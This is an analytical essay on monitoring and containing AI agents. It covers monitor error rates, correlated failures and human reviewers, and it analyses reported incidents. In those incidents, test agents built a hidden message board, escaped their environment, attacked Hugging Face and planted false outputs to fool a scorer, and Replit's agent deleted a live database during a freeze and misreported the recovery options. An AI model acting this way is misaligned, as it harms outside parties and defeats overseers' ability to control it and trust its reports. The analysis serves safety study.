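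Suppose an agent begins posting customer records on a public website, and a stranger copies them one minute later. A monitor detects the problem in two seconds, and a program can cut off the agent's access three seconds later. An automatic cut-off comes 55 seconds before the records are copied. If an employee has to approve it first and takes five minutes, it comes about four minutes too late. Operators can also have enough time but no reliable sign that they need to act, as at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes.

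Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) considers how much monitoring people can do in automated plants and aircraft. An operator can shut down a process by hand if it can safely continue for several minutes while they work out what is wrong, but a failure that takes only seconds needs an automatic response. Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build a process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

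Bainbridge also warns that automatic controls can compensate for a fault until it is too large to control, using up the time available to respond. An agent that keeps a website running by switching from one failing disk to the next could hide the problem until no disks are left.

Unlike most machinery, a computer can hold a command until a monitor has checked it, so the time to harm starts only when the monitor releases the command. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to robots. Its monitor predicts the situation a proposed movement would lead to and estimates the risk before the robot moves.

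Checking every action slows the agent down. At one second per check, a task of 1,000 actions takes about 17 minutes longer. Checking actions one at a time also works poorly when no single action looks harmful. If an agent deletes one old backup a day, deleting the last copy looks the same as deleting any other unless the monitor counts how many remain.

A correct and timely alarm can still end badly if the response is wrong, for example if it halts an agent halfway through moving a database. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore evaluates robot monitors together with the interventions they trigger. It returns the robot to saved states and measures whether the task is still recoverable, not just how many failures the monitor predicted.

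### A million actions a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 1 in 100,000, or about ten a day, is dangerous. A monitor catches 95% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On average, it misses one dangerous action every two days. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 106 is real.

This monitor judges 99.9% of actions correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would judge 99.999% correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore an almost meaningless measure of how well a monitor detects rare events.

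The burden of false alarms depends on how the company responds to them. If an employee spends five minutes on each alarm, the company needs 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten people working eight hours each. Stopping the agent automatically at each alarm saves that labour but interrupts legitimate work. With 100 actions in a typical task, false alarms would stop almost one task in ten. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless actions, a hundredfold improvement.

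How much a second monitor with the same error rates helps depends on how often it misses the same dangerous actions as the first. If the two monitors' misses are independent, the second misses 5% of what the first missed, and a dangerous action gets past both once every 40 days. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second monitor doesn't help, and one still gets through every two days. In general, if the second monitor misses a fraction r of the dangerous actions that the first missed, one gets past both every 2/r days.

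| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses (r) | How often a dangerous action gets past both |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | Once in 40 days |
| 25% | Once in 8 days |
| 50% | Once in 4 days |
| 100% (identical) | Once in 2 days |

These figures assume that either monitor can raise the alarm alone, which could mean almost 2,000 false alarms a day. The company could instead raise an alarm only when both flag the same action. If the monitors' errors are independent, this would cut false alarms to about one a day but let through about one dangerous action a day, twice as many as with a single monitor.

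### Whether two monitors miss the same things

Engineers have long hoped that separately built safeguards would fail independently. In 1978 researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost was a major obstacle, and that people have begun experimenting with the approach again because language models make programs cheap to write.

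Leveson tested the idea with the computer scientist John Knight. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, the missile-defence problem that Ron and colleagues later gave to coding agents. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

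They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed together.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than others. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from the University of California also failed on all 71 of them, so neither would have been any use as its backup. Other pairs of faulty programs never failed together.

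The shared faults came from subtle mistakes that several programmers made independently. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Even the programmer who knew most about such systems made several mistakes that others also made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder. Ordinary testing may also remove one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones.

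The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson caution that other applications may give different results. They claim only that redundancy may help less than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by other researchers confirmed the finding.

Butler and Finelli also explain why nobody can verify independence when failures are very rare. If each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually fail together 1,000 times as often, or once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would have only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure.

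Language models share errors too, and this affects how well they can check one another. When Kim and colleagues used some models to judge others, a judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it had given the same answer itself. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. However, a Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

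A majority vote among models also misses errors that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, which suggests that the other 14 could be used to check the best one. If a company flagged every answer where any other model disagreed with the best model, it would catch at least 83% of the best model's errors. It would also flag many correct answers, because one weak model's wrong answer would be enough to trigger a flag.

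*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similar overlap in forecasts. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

None of these studies measured r directly, and they tested exam questions and forecasts rather than dangerous actions. Kim and colleagues' 60% figure, for example, is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. But together the results make it unsafe to assume that r is close to 5%.

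A company can estimate r by planting dangerous actions. If it plants 10,000 and the first monitor misses 500, it can count how many of those 500 the second monitor also misses. The estimate covers only the kinds of dangerous action that testers thought to plant.

A company may be able to lower r by giving the second monitor different information, instead of having another model read the same text. A program that counts the rows in a database before and after each command does not read the agent's instructions, so it cannot misread them as the agent might. Engineers can also verify such a simple program much more thoroughly than a neural network.

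### Monitors that learn only from success

It is hard to train a monitor on failures that are rare, dangerous to cause and too varied to list. Robotics researchers have therefore built monitors that learn only from successful runs. For *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data from successful runs of tasks such as folding a towel. Their best method gives a high score to observations that would be unlikely in a successful run.

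The researchers then used additional successful runs to set an alarm threshold for each moment of the task. This procedure, called conformal prediction, keeps the share of successful runs that set off the alarm below a limit the user chooses. It does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, because it uses no data on failures.

Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. With the best of their scoring methods chosen for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. The alarm often went off just as the gripper lost hold of an object, which is soon enough to stop the robot from continuing but too late to save something fragile.

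A monitor can be useless if it detects failures too slowly, as one rival method shows. At every step, it generated 256 possible actions and compared them with the previous step's predictions. This took 1.45 seconds, versus about 0.04 for Xu and colleagues' best method. In nearly all the simulated tests, it detected failures only after an average successful run would have finished.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when two warning signs persist. The first is a series of unfamiliar observations. To measure unfamiliarity, the monitor uses a network trained on data from successful runs to imitate a second network with fixed random weights. The imitation is good for familiar observations and poor for unfamiliar ones. The second sign is uncertainty about what to do, which the monitor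 measures by generating many possible actions and checking how spread out they are.

The monitor's five test tasks included folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. With a sensitive threshold, the monitor caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successful runs. A stricter threshold reduced both figures. When either sign alone could raise the alarm, the sensitive version caught every failure but also flagged nearly every successful run.

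*OGAM* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks which object a robot's network is attending to as the robot follows written instructions. Four robot policies completed every task with the standard instructions, but succeeded only 48% to 92% of the time with reworded instructions. The monitor caught 87% to 100% of the failures and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | When the alarm went off |
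|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues, both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length, on average |
| Römer and colleagues, both signs, stricter threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% of the maximum run length, on average |
| Römer and colleagues, either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% of the maximum run length, on average |
| *OGAM* | 87–100% | 3–5% | After 5–12 seconds (medians for the four policies) |

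The results are not directly comparable, because the tasks and failures differed. *OGAM* was tested on failures caused by wording. In these failures, the robot's attention often goes to the wrong object, which a monitor of attention is well suited to detect. A high detection rate also does not mean that the alarms came in time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), for example, counts a failure as caught if the detector raises a warning at any point in the failed run, and reports detection time separately.

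These experiments deliberately included many failures. If a robot instead failed once in 1,000 runs, then over 10,000 runs Römer and colleagues' stricter version would catch about seven of the ten failures and raise about 1,600 false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce about 300.

### Failures that look normal

A monitor that learns from successful runs detects runs that differ from them, including some that will still succeed. Römer and colleagues point out that policies can cope with many unfamiliar situations. One earlier method they tested measured only how far the robot's observations were from familiar ones, and it wrongly flagged about three quarters of successful runs. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem on real robots when they changed the starting conditions, for instance by crumpling a towel and placing an unfamiliar spatula beside it. Thresholds set from ordinary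 runs sometimes flagged almost every run, including the successful ones.

A failure in a familiar-looking situation causes the opposite error, a missed detection, because nothing appears unusual. In most of the failures that *OGAM* did not catch, for example, the robot attended to the right object but physically missed it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, some of the simpler detectors did worse in familiar conditions than in new ones, perhaps because failures in new conditions stand out more clearly from normal successes.

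Suppose 1% of an agent's tasks are unfamiliar and it fails on 10% of those, while it fails on 0.1% of familiar tasks. An unfamiliar task is 100 times as likely to fail, but familiar tasks are so much more common that they account for about half of all failures. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar task and no others would miss that half, and nine in ten of the tasks it flagged would not fail.

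Measuring uncertainty helps only if the agent is uncertain when it goes wrong. The video-game agents that ran past the coin moved as skilfully as ever, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost its stones. Suppose an office agent pays a forged invoice that looks like a regular supplier's. Both the document and the action are familiar, and the only sign of failure is an account number that differs from the one in the company's records. A monitor has to check those records to catch the failure.

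Rare combinations of ordinary events, such as a timeout, a reordered field and an unusual phrase, are also hard for a monitor to catch. Almost every long task contains some combination that has not occurred before, so a monitor that flagged every new one would raise alarms almost constantly.

### People as monitors

A company may not be able to rely on people to catch what an automatic monitor misses. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concludes that people cannot watch for unlikely faults and that an automatic alarm must do it, which leaves the problem of who notices when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

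Companies often automate a task because a computer does it better, and then ask a person to check the computer. If the computer decides faster and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Someone who has only been watching also needs time to understand the situation before taking over, which slows decisions in an emergency. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process.

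People also miss rare things when they are actively looking for them. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports the same tendency in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. Targets are even rarer in breast cancer screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

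Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Immediate feedback after each decision strengthened the bias against reporting targets, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be an overestimate, and few experiments used targets rarer than 1%.

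Another explanation is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, and in a quarter of the searches the researchers asked afterwards whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between rare and common targets. If that is right, shorter shifts might help more than instructions to report anything suspicious. However, the rare targets appeared in 10% of searches, far more often than an AI agent causes disasters.

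In the example with a million actions a day, about 0.9% of alarms are real, close to the 1% in Wolfe's experiment. If reviewers missed 30% of real alarms, they would wrongly dismiss almost three dangerous actions a day. The monitor and reviewers together would stop only about two thirds of dangerous actions, although the monitor alone detects 95%.

The company might do better with a less sensitive monitor. Suppose one catches only 90% of dangerous actions but raises ten false alarms a day. Reviewers would then see 19 alarms a day, nearly half of them real. If they missed 7% of the real ones, they would stop 84% of all dangerous actions. These figures are only illustrative, because checking an agent's actions is different from searching an image. Still, a company should measure the monitor and its reviewers together.

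Wolfe and colleagues also tried several ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one method worked, which was to break up longer periods of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts of common targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. A company could insert similar bursts of planted cases into its reviewers' work. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system, so reviewers should probably know that some cases are tests.

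*Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, so the same person might well find the target on another attempt. But people tended to miss hard-to-see targets repeatedly. A second review is therefore most useful when the evidence of danger is plain and the first reviewer happened to overlook it.

### The case for monitoring

An important advantage of monitoring over designing failures out is that it does not require a list of causes. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to place a square on a peg. It sometimes dropped the square early or late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. The researchers did not have to describe any of these failures to the monitor or give it examples. A monitor can also watch for a hazard directly. If it checks every hour that a current backup exists, it can raise the alarm whether the cause is an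 agent, an employee or a broken disk.

An imperfect monitor can still prevent a lot of harm. The one in the example can cut dangerous actions from ten a day to one every two days, provided that the response is correct and in time. This twentyfold reduction does not require knowing why the agents fail. If the company can undo the damage from the remaining actions, it may not need anything better.

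Monitors should improve as AI does. A company can replace the model in its monitor without retraining the agents, and a more capable model should be better at interpreting what the agents are doing. Each failure the monitor catches also gives developers an example to study that they may not have had before release.

This improvement has to keep pace with the number of actions agents take. If the company's agents take five times as many actions and are no safer per action, the monitor's miss rate has to fall from 5% to 1% to keep misses at one every two days. Its false-alarm rate also has to fall by 80%, or reviewers will have more work.

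Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so better models may also make errors that are harder for other models to catch. If a company upgrades both its agents and its monitor, the agents could make fewer mistakes while the monitor misses a larger share of them. If dangerous actions fell from ten a day to five while the miss rate rose from 5% to 10%, an average of one would still get through every two days. The company would see about half as many real alarms and might conclude that it had become safer.

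## Whether AI companies notice and act on warnings

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if people act on it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble almost seven weeks earlier, so the incident is a good test of how a leading AI company responds to warnings when it has time to act.

### Seven weeks of warnings

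OpenAI was measuring how well two models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more persistent research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on the test. The table gives the dates and decisions from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

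| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Work with the models continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
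| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the internal service that hosted the board, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline, repaired it and restarted it |
| 7 July | | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
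| 19–20 July | Another alert led to an investigation | Stopped the tests, recognised its agents' likely role and told Hugging Face |

The attack came about 46 days after the first sighting and 14 days after the alert of 27 June. Staff could have paused the test at any point without putting anyone in danger.

The responders on 27 June read the alert correctly, identifying the right test and finding that agents were using the message board. Yet OpenAI reports that the leaders who handled the outage a week later were not aware of the board or its significance. They repaired the faults they had found in the surrounding system, left the model's policy unchanged, and restarted the tests. The next day, agents had a new board. The agents that built it came from a model that had trained while the earlier board was in use.

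OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that OpenAI's report includes none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap because the right remedy depends on why on-call staff didn't respond sooner. They may have trusted the containment, or they may have thought they lacked the authority to stop a test.

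Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### A rare trigger and a common response

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goal. None of these was rare in this test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. If a company gives 20,000 agents one task each, drawn evenly from such a set, about 4,400 will get one that no model has solved. OpenAI values persistence because hard problems require it, and agents had been leaving one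 another messages since May.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports how far the behaviour spread. Its researchers work for the evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than about 3.5% did so.

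But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. If each had independently had a 3.5% chance of joining, about 19 would have joined, but more than 480 did, though some may have taken part only briefly. The 533 were not typical, because most agents never found the board. The 90% figure therefore describes how agents behaved once they had met the trigger, and the 3.5% figure is low mostly because so few agents met it.

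A single agent can create the trigger for all the others. Suppose that one agent in 20,000 would start a message board. A trial with 1,000 agents has about a 5% chance of including one, but a run with 20,000 has a 63% chance. Once the board exists, hundreds of agents that would never have started one may join it. Testing agents one at a time would never reveal this, because a lone agent has no messages to find.

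Training had also made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their task and had sometimes earned a reward for it. The most serious kinds of unauthorised communication had also risen sharply. Every copy of the model shared whatever tendency the training had produced.

OpenAI's better argument is that the setting was unusual. The agents ran without the safeguards that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products reduced the agents' tendency to compromise other systems more than 100-fold. The agents were also given impossible hacking tasks, which few customers set. But wider use of agents could offset part of this reduction in risk.

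### What each school would say

Perrow's concept of interactive complexity explains how the trouble began. OpenAI provided the internal service that hosted the board so that agents could get software without contacting outside sources directly. This precaution connected agents that were supposed to be separate, and nobody had planned for what persistent agents with impossible tasks might do with the connection.

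The theory fits the following weeks less well, because the system was not yet tightly coupled and people had time to step in. That changed on 11 July. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another reproduced it, hundreds of agents switched to the attack within hours. Perrow excluded accidents that involved large, avoidable mistakes, and the decision of 27 June may have been such a mistake. He would reply that warnings look clearer in hindsight, and judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been harmless. Still, the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had to guess what a stuck valve might cause, whereas OpenAI's responders had already found agents misusing an internal service.

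Researchers of high-reliability organisations would call this a failure of vigilance. They recommend responding strongly even to faint signals, and these signals were not faint. What one group of staff knew in May, and another in June, did not reach the people who decided to restart the tests. This explanation has the usual weakness that any accident can be described as a lapse. A more useful question is whether better practices would have changed the outcome.

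OpenAI has since introduced a rule that gives its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes from receiving a severe alert to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity, and no one has to prove any longer that it is dangerous before stopping it. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to pause the test on 27 June, because the alert was genuine.

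OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, which would have been enough time to act. However, OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its detection of the behaviour involved, so the estimate is weak evidence of whether the monitor would catch an unfamiliar failure. A useful estimate would also include the number of false alarms.

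Engineers in the system safety tradition would ask why the outcome depended on a judgement by on-call staff. They would have treated agents' control of an internal service as a hazard, whatever the agents meant to do with it. Before restarting the tests, they would have required evidence that agents could not communicate or reach outside systems by any route, not just the ones that responders had blocked. OpenAI removed the service from the test environment only after recognising the service's role in the attack.

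The three explanations are compatible but apply to different periods. Until about 10 July, vigilant staff could have prevented the attack, and the design made their vigilance necessary. Once hundreds of agents had joined in, the staff would have had to act within hours. Changes to the test environment may not be enough in future. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

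### What incident records contain

An organisation preoccupied with failure collects and studies its near misses, and AI companies had plenty to study before July. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for a report it published in May 2026, the month OpenAI's staff first saw the message board. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all contributed to the report.

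METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to stop or detect the agent. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None involved effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all if companies had applied it.

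The list cannot show how often such incidents happen, or which company has the most. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may disclose more than other companies, so ranking companies by number of incidents could penalise it for openness. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

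Public databases have the same problem. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026, 11 of which concerned agents, cybersecurity and related misuse. He warns that the numbers partly reflect which topics the editors chose to research. For example, sixty cases from one country might appear only because someone had searched its newspapers.

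A company can do better by searching all its own records, because it then knows how many runs it searched. Anthropic did this in July. According to TechFeed, it reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which its Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. One model continued after concluding that it had probably reached a real system.

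This review is a sign that the company is learning, but it also shows how much a company can miss until it has a reason to look. If an error affects one run in 23,500, a reviewer who checks 1,000 random runs has only about a 4% chance of seeing it.

### Who investigates, and what they may ask

Records help prevent accidents only if someone works out the causes. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that public reports rarely contain enough information to do this, because companies treat an agent's reasoning and browsing history as sensitive. They want developers to keep logs of agents' activity, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used, and to give investigators access on request.

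Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups: system factors, such as training data and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. In July, the rewards for probing other systems were a system factor, and the impossible tasks were a contextual factor. The decision to let the test continue does not fit easily into any group. The aviation scheme that partly inspired the framework has categories for supervision and organisational influences, and a scheme for AI incidents needs them too.

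METR proposed on 28 July that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned remedies addressed the cause. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, and a full investigation could take months.

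The investigation that followed was much narrower. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI set the period and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six of the questions closely matched ones that METR had already published. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the safeguards had worked. The investigators could not run the main model. Almost all the records dated from 7 July or later, after OpenAI had made its most important decisions.

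The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

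Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, were more alarmed by the limits of the investigation than by its findings. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a page on the forum LessWrong, called for investigators to get the kind of access that US air-accident investigators have, and for the law to require it if companies refuse. A legal duty to grant this access would remove the worry about future invitations. But it would have to cover models that companies use only internally, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not apply to the model that OpenAI blames.

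### Learning under commercial pressure

The organisations that the Berkeley researchers admired could usually delay their work. However, Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, says that two employees emailed executives months before the attack to warn that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. The employees said the company added no safeguards in response. The US Navy, by contrast, did not punish junior sailors who halted flights over a false alarm.

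Accounts like this come to light because an accident followed, so we cannot tell from them how many warnings the company heeded. But these warnings were not isolated. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Reuters, 2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in 2022. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every report seriously, has slowed some development and needs to improve faster, according to the Chinese-language account *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026).

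The clearest evidence that OpenAI has changed is that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, even though it had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

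This decision reversed the priorities that the two employees had described, but OpenAI made it under unusually intense scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. A similar decision without such pressure would be stronger evidence that OpenAI acts on warnings. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The short interval could mean that its developers fixed the problems quickly or had little time to look for new ones.

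Rapid change also makes old lessons less reliable. In the incidents that METR catalogued, agents had not effectively tampered with the evidence. In July, at least 96 of the 1,300 or so records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false outputs planted by agents. All of these were small, obvious tests, and were meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But a company that had relied on the catalogue's conclusion would already have needed to revise it. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

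Outside evaluators now have longer access than the investigators had in the summer. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

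Evaluators who are present before an accident can notice a pattern that busy staff have come to accept, and can question decisions while there is still time to change them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, while these evaluators are there because the companies invited them. The evaluators' right to publish a warning is also weaker than a sailor's authority to stop the work.

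Some of this outside work tests safeguards before they are needed, as a high-reliability organisation would. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. METR had done the same at Anthropic in March. These exercises test whether a monitor raises the alarm, but on 27 June the alarm worked and people then failed to respond properly. To judge whether the response has improved, outsiders would need to know how many severe alerts OpenAI's teams have received under the 30-minute rule, and how often they paused the work when a release was due.

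## What can be designed out of an AI agent system, and at what cost

If OpenAI's agents had been unable to leave their test environment, they could not have attacked Hugging Face, whether or not anyone acted on the warnings. Safety engineers prefer removing a hazard to detecting it because safety then depends less on people and monitors. But designers have to know what to restrict, and the restrictions also block some useful work.

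### Limits on authority

The simplest limit is to withhold a permission. An agent that answers customers' questions about their orders needs to read the orders database but not to change it. If the database rejects all write commands from the agent, it blocks them whatever their cause, whether a chance error, a misunderstood instruction or an email from a stranger who wants the records deleted. Adversarial training, by contrast, protected KataGo mainly against attacks like the ones it had trained on.

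Some jobs require dangerous actions, but a company can often make them reversible. A delete command can move files to a store that the agent cannot reach, which a separate program empties after 30 days. An outgoing email can wait ten minutes so that someone can cancel it. But nobody can take back an email that a customer has read, and privacy law may require a company to erase some data permanently.

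Caps on scale limit the damage an agent can do before anyone notices. If an agent can pay out at most $10,000 a day and an accountant checks its payments every morning, a fault costs about $10,000 at worst, whatever caused it. The cap has to cover all copies of the agent together, because a thousand copies with separate caps could lose $10 million in a day if the same trigger made them all fail. A cap on speed works similarly. If an agent can delete only 100 records an hour and staff notice within eight hours, they have at most 800 records to restore.

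### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin tried one and got the data back, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces.

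The freeze was an instruction, so it worked only if the agent obeyed it. Replit could have enforced it by removing the agent's write access during the freeze. The deletion was reversible all along. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes". Lemkin nearly failed to recover the data because he first asked the agent whether recovery was possible. A company that relies on recovery therefore needs staff who have practised starting it themselves.

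Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Tom's Hardware reports that within days Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". According to Fortune, it also improved its rollback system and began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

Separating the databases is the strongest of these measures. An agent that can reach only a development copy cannot delete the live one, whether or not anyone can explain why it failed. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", which is poor evidence of what happened inside the network. But "categorically" is too strong, because an agent's changes in development are meant to reach the live database eventually. If a developer approves an update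 that contains a destructive command, it will still delete the data. Separation does let the developer run the update on a copy first and see what it does.

### What recovery is worth

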